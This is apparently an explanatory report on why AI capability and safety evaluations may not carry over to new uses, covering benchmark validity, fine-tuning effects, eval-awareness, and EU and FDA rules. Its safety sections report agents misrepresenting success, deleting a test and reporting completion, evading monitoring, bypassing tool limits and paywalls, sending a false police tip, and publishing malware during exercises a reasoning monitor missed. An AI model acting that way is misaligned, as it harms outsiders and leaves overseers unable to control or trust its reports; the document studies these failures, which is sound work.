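On familiar tasks, ADeLe distinguished success from failure no better than the trained language model did. It did better than the language model on less familiar questions, which are what a buyer with a new use faces. Predictions from the summary of the words were nearly as good as the others on familiar tasks but no better than chance on new benchmarks. Anyone who offers a method for predicting a model's performance should therefore test it on tasks that were not used to develop it.

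ADeLe predicted overall success rates better than it identified individual failures. On new benchmarks, its probability estimates differed from the actual success rates by less than four percentage points on average, so a manager could use them to predict roughly how many of 1,000 cases a model would get right. But its AUC was 0.75, which means that if it compared a case the model gets right with one the model gets wrong, it would give the wrong one the higher chance of success about a quarter of the time. That makes it a poor way to decide which cases need no human check.

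The results were also worse for models trained to reason at length before answering, as the strongest models since then have been. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. The best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the fall to a shortage of very hard questions and propose extending the scales upwards. Current models are much stronger than o1, so the same questions would reveal even less about where they fail.

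An article on Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The closest figures in the 2025 preprint are AUCs of 0.882 and 0.870, but these are for familiar tasks, and AUC is different from accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. Even a true accuracy of 88% for GPT-4o would need to be compared with the 71% achieved by always predicting success, since the model answered 71% of the questions correctly.

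All of these benchmarks, including the "new" ones, also consist of written questions with answers that a grader can mark. Few of the questions involve understanding other people's beliefs or moving through space. The benchmarks are much more similar to one another than to a task such as choosing which patients a nurse should phone.

### Is there a general ability behind the scores?

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists often explain this by a shared factor called general ability. This factor helps explain why one aptitude test can predict performance in many jobs. Language models' scores also rise together, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single dominant dimension may lie behind many of their correlations. Even if it does, a model with high general ability may not cope with a new job the way a bright recruit often does.

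But a correlation between models may have a different cause. Suppose last year's models average 40% on each of two benchmarks and this year's average 70%. Within each year, the two scores are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If there are equal numbers of models from each year, the correlation across all of them is

$$\frac{15^2}{15^2+5^2}=\frac{225}{250}=0.90$$

because each year's average is 15 points from the overall average of 55%. The correlation looks impressive, but it shows only that newer models are better at both. It would not help a buyer choose between two of this year's models.

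Desai and colleagues partly ruled out this explanation by repeating their analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024. The findings held in both groups. But each group may still have included both small and large models, and size can produce the same effect as age.

Factors found among models may also be less stable than those found among people. Zhou and colleagues point out that samples of people change little over time, whereas developers keep adding new kinds of model. Two studies published within about a year of each other found different factors after the set of models had changed. ADeLe instead estimates each model's abilities from that model's answers alone, so adding another model does not change those estimates.

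Developers can also raise some abilities without raising others. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training a model to work through problems step by step improved its logical and quantitative reasoning. Small models trained on the output of a larger reasoning model gained much of its reasoning ability but little of its knowledge. A user who had learned from earlier models to expect wide knowledge alongside strong reasoning would have overestimated how much these small models knew.

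A developer may also train a model specifically to do well on a popular benchmark, which Salaudeen and colleagues compare to teaching to the test. The score can then overstate the model's ability, as a GATB score could after coaching. Models could still have a shared ability, but the evidence for it has to come from new tasks and new models, because the correlations that suggested it may not last.

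### How good are the benchmarks?

Even a real ability will be hard to predict from a poor test. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading AI conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests to compare results. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately well, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

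Bean and colleagues give an example of how convenient questions can mislead. Some benchmarks use problems from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, so its writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore does not show that a model can handle the same problems with awkward numbers, which would be common in an engineering firm's work.

Another danger is contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. About 43% of the benchmarks reused material from earlier ones, which makes this more likely. Suppose 30% of a test's questions were in the training data, and the model gets 98% of those right from memory but only 60% of the others. Its score is 0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 60%, or about 71%. On entirely new questions it would score 60%, but the published result would not show this. A contaminated score therefore overstates the model's ability by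 an unknown amount, though the model may still be capable.

Tests of agents have further problems. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, presumably because leaving the booking unchanged was sometimes the right result. Many of these benchmarks also use a language model to play a customer. Caban describes research that compared such simulated customers with real ones in four countries. Changing the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulations understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

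Caban suggests multiplying the shares of a test's validity that survive each stage. If choosing the tasks, simulating the users and grading the results preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the validity, only 42% of it remains. The calculation shows how several modest flaws can add up to a serious one, but Caban presents it as a rule of thumb. The loss from grading could not be measured for any of the benchmarks Caban examined, and there is no agreed way to express validity as a percentage.

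Buyers often cannot tell whether the model on offer is set up like the one that was tested, because published scores often omit the configuration. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the settings used to generate the answers. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

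### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A benchmark usually tests a model alone, but many uses involve a person who has to ask the right questions and act on the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores on written biology questions lead to useful help in a laboratory. Leading models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting, which raised the concern that they might help untrained people acquire dangerous skills.

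The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI, namely the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose these models for their scores on written tests of laboratory protocols, virology and cloning, and ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

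The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). For growing cells alone, the success rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but that result deserves less weight because it excludes people who dropped out and is one of several comparisons.

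The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but the actual rates were far lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For example, suppose a task has ten steps and a novice has a 75% chance of getting through each. About 5.6% of novices would finish (0.75^10). If AI raised the chance at each step to 80%, 10.7% would finish. In a group of 77, that is about eight people instead of four, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

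Other results suggest some benefit. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached each of 21 steps. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These models probably gave novices modest help, and much less than people had expected from the models' scores on written tests. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the other group.

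Records of participants' activity help explain the gap. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and novices often could not spot these mistakes, though an expert might have. The AI group ordered its materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to order the right ones. About 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

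In Salaudeen and colleagues' terms, the written tests and the trial had different objects. The tests measured how well a model answered questions phrased by experts, while the trial measured what a novice could do with the model's help. High test scores were sound evidence of how well the model answered such questions, but much weaker evidence of what a novice could do with it. The same would apply if an employer gave untrained staff a model with excellent legal or accounting scores.

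Hong and colleagues note that randomised trials in education, software development and political persuasion have also produced results that people did not expect from benchmarks. Yet evaluators seldom study models and their users together. Caban cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% assessed technical performance, 30% assessed how people fared with the system, and only 15% did both. Companies may not know more about their own results. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) point out in *CIRCLE* that estimates of the financial return on AI come from surveys of executives, whose answers may reflect what they hope for more than what has changed.

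Applying a trial's results to other conditions also requires extrapolation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, and stating which people, tasks and models its findings should apply to. The laboratory trial tested mid-2025 models with novices who had four hours of training in using AI. Newer models are more capable, and people are getting better at using them, so a developer cannot cite the trial as evidence that a current model would give novices little help.

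The trial also can't be used to estimate how much more a model would help in practice if its benchmark scores rose. If a new model scores ten points higher on a virology test, many more novices might finish, or it might make no difference because they still cannot handle the equipment. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the trial with both models and similar participants.

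## Does safety shown in one setting survive in another?

A safety evaluation measures how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe the harm would be, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the new model scored better on a particular set of tests. Like a capability score, a safety score may reveal little about untested uses.

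### Safety depends on the whole system

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft letters to patients, and the model gives a wrong dose in one letter in 200. Out of 10,000 letters, 50 contain a wrong dose. If a doctor reads every letter and catches nine in ten of these mistakes, five of the 50 letters reach patients, but all 50 do if the model sends them without review. A test of the model alone would show the same error rate in both cases.

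Safety depends on the whole system, which includes the doctor, the model's instructions, the tools and accounts it can use, and the people who rely on it. Changing any of these can make the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) safer or more dangerous.

Safety also depends on how skilled the model is. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the model appears to be the best aligned it had released, meaning roughly that it behaves as its developers intend. But the model was also more capable than earlier ones, and people used it more autonomously. Its skill in software engineering and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. Suppose an older model tries to bypass a restriction in 2% of tasks and succeeds one time in ten, while a newer model tries in 1% and succeeds six times in ten. The newer model bypasses the restriction in 0.6% of tasks,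 three times the older model's 0.2%, even though it tries half as often.

### From chat to agents with tools

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested models with harmful requests, both as chatbots and as agents that could operate a web browser. Models that refused in chat often went ahead as agents. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to harmful misuse when they operated a computer through its graphical interface, NDTV reported in February 2026. Perhaps refusal training consists mostly of conversations, which look very different from a series of clicks and web pages.

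Tests can also understate how safely agents behave in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared six models in safety tests and in real use, on long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use.

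The gap may exist because the models misunderstood the tests. It was largest for models that most often misstated a test's purpose. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that this was an evaluation, it made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it. An agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

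Evaluators therefore need to know how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often it happens. Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits, and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a writer using the name cheema objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The objection is a good one, because the audit overstated the model's safety if the awareness made the model more careful, and understated its safety if the awareness led to the kind of misunderstanding that Hsu and Arnesen describe.

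Records of real work avoid this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent asked to update some tests deleted one it could not convert and reported that the conversion was complete. A company that runs 1,000 sessions a week could expect about 20 of each kind of failure if its work resembles the sample. It could not get such an estimate from tests that search for failures. Anthropic, for example, has published simulations of agents altering records and hiding code changes, and presents them as examples that developers can use to measure similar failures.

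### From the original model to a fine-tuned one

Many organisations fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of their own work. This changes the weights, so the original safety tests were run on a slightly different model from the one in use.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without disclosing them. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should control humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of these questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

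The original model's safety survived two similar changes. The misaligned answers did not appear when researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code, or when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user requested it for a security class. The misalignment therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, and an organisation could not have predicted it from the topic of its training data.

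The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests. An organisation that repeated only the refusal tests after fine-tuning might have concluded that nothing important had changed. To detect the change, it would also have needed to ask the model ordinary questions, including some unrelated to code.

### From general to medical use

A change of field can alter what counts as a safe answer. Anthropic's guide to safety evaluations gives the example of someone who asks for a drug dose with no harmful intent but could be hurt by a wrong answer. Suppose a general test has 100 such questions, and the model refuses 40, answers 58 correctly and gets two wrong. If the test counts refusals as safe, the model scores 98%. But a nurse who needs the dose gets a correct answer only 58% of the time, and the refusals may delay treatment.

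In medicine, failing to recommend something can do more harm than recommending the wrong thing. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists for advice. Depending on the model, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test, made up 76.6% of the errors. A safety test that looks only for dangerous statements would miss most of these errors.

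Models with higher scores on general AI and medical knowledge benchmarks tended to be safer, but the correlations were only 0.61 to 0.64, so the scores accounted for about 40% of the variation in safety between models. The scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but two models with the same score could differ a good deal in how safe their advice is. The best models did better on safety than generalist doctors, so a general-purpose model can be safe enough to help with this kind of work.

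However, that result comes from cases written by doctors, and patients write differently. The models that Basu and colleagues tested caught far fewer hazards in patients' real messages than in scripted ones. A hospital would need to test the model on messages from its own patients before relying on either result.

### When Anthropic's tests reached real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It describes four kinds of action that Claude had taken:

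- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it had for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip as mentioning "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields blank.

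A model tested on the live web can affect other people, because a form it submits goes to a real office. People who run tests usually assume this can't happen, which is true when the test is a list of exam questions. Scoring only the final answer can also hide the problem, because a model that gets the right answer by avoiding a fee scores as well as one that gets it legitimately. Better-designed tests would not have prevented all of the actions, since some happened during Anthropic's internal use.

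Anthropic says the real-world impact of the cases it has found was minimal. It told the White House and the agencies involved, and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents. *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* (title translated from Ukrainian; Dmytro Syzov, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledged its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer. Cutting off the internet protects outsiders but makes the tests less like the work customers give the model, so Anthropic now has to argue that behaviour on an imitation of the web predicts behaviour on the real one.

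Earlier incidents show how difficult that argument is. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the exercises connected. As is standard in such tests, the models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

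Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Researchers reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. A clearer instruction about which systems were off limits might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7 but not Mythos 5.

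The audit before release had found no sign of such severe misbehaviour. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The improvement is large, but in every case the newer models first correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so the results don't show how often they would do the same on the real internet.

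Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says the safeguards on its released products would add protection. It checked some of these safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters that check an agent's actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the worst case, the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The same weights would therefore have done much less damage in a released product than in the test, but an organisation that relied on the reasoning monitor alone would not have been protected against the Mythos 5 incident.

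Before it found the October cases, Anthropic had described several changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. One was a program that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic has also added tests for the specific behaviours and given METR, an independent AI evaluator, access to investigate the incidents.

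### Which system did DeepMind's safety case cover?

A developer can state the setting in which it considers a model safe by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model could cause such harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks that require these abilities and concluded that the model lacked at least one of them.

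In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) praise DeepMind's argument as unusually explicit, but they could not tell whether it covered only the language model or also the scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails around it. The difference matters because an agent with notes from last week's work and access to a code repository may be able to do things that the model alone cannot.

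The safety case also applies only to "internal deployment", without specifying which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, or who would oversee them. The term might mean a few researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search, Android and Gmail.

Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show great stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. They rated the two matching claims about situational awareness the same way. They judged how strongly a result supported a claim by how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

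Suppose that a model without an ability fails the tests for it 95% of the time, while a model that has the ability on such tasks fails 10% of the time (these numbers are invented). If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, a failure raises the probability that the model lacks the ability from 50% to 90% (0.95 / 1.05). Now suppose the alternative is that the model has the ability only when it can use tools and memory, which the tests don't provide, and that such a model fails 70% of the time. If this seemed as likely beforehand as the model lacking the ability, the same failure raises the probability that it lacks the ability from 50% to only 58% (0.95 / 1.65).

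The reviewers also doubt that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. The crash happened because the update had access to a privileged system and ordinary checks failed. DeepMind could reply that its safety case concerns scheming, not accidents, and the reviewers infer that it covers only harm from misalignment. But a manager deciding whether it is safe to give the model access to such a system would need an argument that covers accidents too.

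The review is limited because the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. They also judged the document by the standards for a deployment decision but could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one. Their objection about the boundary holds either way, because nobody can reuse the safety case for a new configuration without knowing which configuration it covered.

### How realistic are studies of loss of control?

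Some safety research looks for signs that people could lose control of advanced AI agents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to this. It adapted Salaudeen and colleagues' validity framework to rate whether each study measured the right property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold in real deployment, which is called external validity.

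Three authors rated each study independently and settled differences by majority vote. If a study was insufficient on any of the three counts, they called its conclusion speculative. They rated a property weakly plausible or weakly implausible if the study mostly warranted caution, and highly plausible or highly implausible if it was mostly sound.

| Property | Overall judgment | State of the evidence |
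|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, but the prompts were often artificial |
| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, with low rates |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | The soundest study found evidence against it, and two found evidence for it |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
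| Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion and self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments or both |

None of the 19 studies had high external validity. "Weakly plausible" here describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. A danger could be quite likely and still get this rating if researchers had studied it only in artificial settings. Low external validity also does not indicate whether a result is too alarming or too reassuring. Uuk and colleagues suspect that artificial tests may understate the real risk, but the agents that Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved better in use than in tests.

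The verdict on situational awareness is the least stable, since stricter scoring would have changed it to "highly implausible" and more generous scoring to "weakly plausible". It is also out of date, because the review covers models available up to mid-2025. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that awareness of being tested now often influences a model's behavior. A developer who cited the older studies to argue that a current model lacks this awareness would be relying on evidence from much weaker models.

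The incidents at Anthropic happened on the real internet, so they have some of the realism these studies lack. But the company found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. So although the incidents are good evidence of recklessness, they don't help much in judging the power-seeking that concerns Uuk and colleagues. Better evidence may be hard to get, since a fully realistic test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet would be dangerous.

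### Military use of general-purpose models

Armed forces now use models that developers built mainly for the public. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic says its versions of Claude for national security agencies underwent the same safety testing as its other models and refuse less often when working with classified information. Fewer refusals may help an analyst cleared to read the documents, but tests designed for public use of a model can't establish whether the analyst can rely on its answers.

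Before release, developers evaluate models most thoroughly for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that this focus has drawn attention away from how armed forces already use AI, especially for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. A test of whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen provides no evidence about how often it would mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

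They also object to the use of commercial models and conclude that military AI may need to be kept separate from them. Commercial models may have learned personal data that an adversary could use for surveillance or targeting, and connecting them to military systems gives attackers more ways in.

Defence users add tests of their own, but the requirements depend on the use. A Pentagon directive updated in 2023 calls for realistic operational testing of autonomous weapons. A model that summarises intelligence for a commander is not a weapon, so the directive does not require the same testing for it, even though the commander may use the summary to choose a target. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that military uses of these models should meet the established standards for safety-critical and defence systems, and that AI companies have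 promoted looser ones.

The White House argued for faster adoption in an October 2024 memorandum, which told national security agencies to use the most capable models and warned that the United States could otherwise lose ground to its rivals. Supporters can add that a separate military model would probably be weaker than the best commercial ones and so might make more mistakes about targets. This is a reasonable objection to complete separation, but not to testing the commercial models in the jobs that armed forces give them.

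Such tests would have to include the people who check the model's work. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 assessments of possible targets, and 20 contain a serious error. Analysts with an hour for each assessment might catch 90% of the errors and miss two. If the model's speed leads commanders to expect an answer within a minute, the analysts might catch only half and miss ten.

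## Who has to show that a new use is supported?

When an army or a hospital gives a general-purpose model a job that its developer never tested, somebody has to supply the missing evidence or decide to go ahead without it. The testing profession's Standard 1.4 makes whoever proposes the new use responsible for supplying that evidence. The European Union's AI Act instead starts from the maker's stated purpose for the system, and transfers the maker's duties to the user only in certain cases.

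### The purpose the provider wrote down

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is an organisation that uses it. Most of the duties for a "high-risk" system fall on the provider, which has to manage the system's risks, test and document it, and check that it meets the Act's requirements (a conformity assessment). The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

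Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. According to *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the Act defines this purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's technical documents, instructions and sales materials. An advertisement can therefore widen the purpose beyond what the instructions describe.

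The provider of a high-risk system must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that people's ordinary behaviour makes likely. For example, a company that sells a tool for choosing whom to interview can predict that some managers will use the tool's scores to set starting salaries. The company has to consider what harm this might do, but it does not have to show that the scores are a good basis for salaries.

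A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer or anyone else becomes the provider in three situations:

- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
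- They substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
- They change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. The third rule is awkwardly worded, because the intended purpose is by definition what the provider intended, so a deployer can't change it. Presumably the rule means that a deployer that puts a system to a high-risk use is responsible for that use as if it had sold the system for it.

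These rules will not require new evidence for some new uses that need it. Suppose a provider says its tool is for "recruitment" but has tested it only on applicants for receptionist jobs. A hospital that uses the tool to shortlist surgeons has probably not changed the intended purpose, so the hospital remains a deployer. The provider should have had evidence for all the jobs its description covers, but if it didn't, Article 25 does not require the hospital to supply the missing evidence.

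### A chatbot that screens job applicants

A retailer might pay for a general chatbot to draft emails, then use it to read job applications and rank the applicants. Recruiters would interview the top 20 out of every 200.

The Act's list of high-risk purposes, Annex III, includes employment decisions. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. A chatbot that only put every CV into the same layout might qualify. But a ranking that determines which 20 people get an interview does influence the outcome, and the exception never applies to systems that profile individuals. Having a recruiter approve the list would not help. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports the Commission's view that human involvement does not affect whether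 a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose.

So the retailer is using a high-risk system, but whether it is also the provider depends on what the chatbot company said. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as presuming that a product sold for many purposes has high-risk purposes unless the company has clearly and consistently excluded them in all the relevant documents. A sentence in the terms of service may not be enough, especially if the company's marketing mentions recruitment.

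| What the chatbot company said | Who is the provider of the hiring system? | What Article 25(2) requires of the company |
|---|---|---|
| It promoted the chatbot for hiring, or for work in general without excluding hiring | Probably the company | Nothing, because it already has the provider's duties |
| It sold the chatbot only for customer service and did not mention high-risk uses | The retailer | Technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing |
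| It clearly ruled out high-risk uses everywhere | The retailer | Nothing |

Freshfields, another law firm, expects that employers will usually be deployers, as in the first row. In the other two rows, the retailer has to carry out the conformity assessment itself. For hiring systems, the Act does not require an outside body to check the result.

The case in the last row is the hardest for the retailer, which has the whole burden of proof and the weakest claim to the company's evidence. The exemption is fair to a company that told its customers not to use the chatbot this way. Other parts of the Act may still help the retailer. Article 25 separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, though it's unclear how far this would oblige a company that had ruled out the use. A retailer in this position would usually do better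 to buy a product intended for hiring.

None of these duties binds the retailer yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted that year, postponed them. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, from 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The retailer still has to obey the laws on discrimination and data protection.

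### When the change is to the model itself

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the chatbot. The developer of such a model must provide information about its intended tasks, acceptable uses, and training and test data to companies that build on it. Developers of free and open-source models may be exempt.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the company has to document only its changes and the new training data. This is guidance, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the AI Act differently.

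Fine-tuning will rarely reach that threshold. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on two million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly three million times less than the threshold. Yet fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to make it give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. The amount of computing is therefore a poor guide to whether the old safety tests still apply, though it can reasonably be used to judge whether somebody has in effect made a new model.

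A company below the threshold can still become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. But if its use is not high-risk, neither rule requires it to repeat the original tests.

### Medical devices in the United States

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but its rules for medical devices tie evidence closely to use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for a stated intended use. Most devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale with the same intended use. If the manufacturer makes a major change to the intended use, it needs a new clearance.

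Several companies sell software that checks brain scans for blocked arteries and alerts a specialist to a possible stroke. The FDA cleared it to get urgent scans to a specialist sooner, while a doctor still reads every scan. In 2022 the agency wrote to healthcare providers because it was concerned that some might be relying on the software for diagnosis. It warned that the software does not replace a doctor's reading and may not examine every vessel.

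Suppose the software catches 90% of blockages, and 50 patients have one. If doctors read every scan, the five missed patients wait their normal turn. If the hospital instead sends home everyone without an alert, those five go home with an untreated stroke. The error rate is the same in both cases, but the manufacturer's evidence that the software saves time would not support the second use.

Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the FDA to authorise some future changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes, how each one will be tested, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, an authorised plan might let the manufacturer retrain the stroke software for a new type of scanner without another submission, provided that accuracy on a fixed set of scans does not fall. But the device has to stay within its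 intended use, so the plan could not cover a change from alerts to diagnoses. Similarly, the AI Act does not count a planned change as a substantial modification if the provider covered it in the original conformity assessment.

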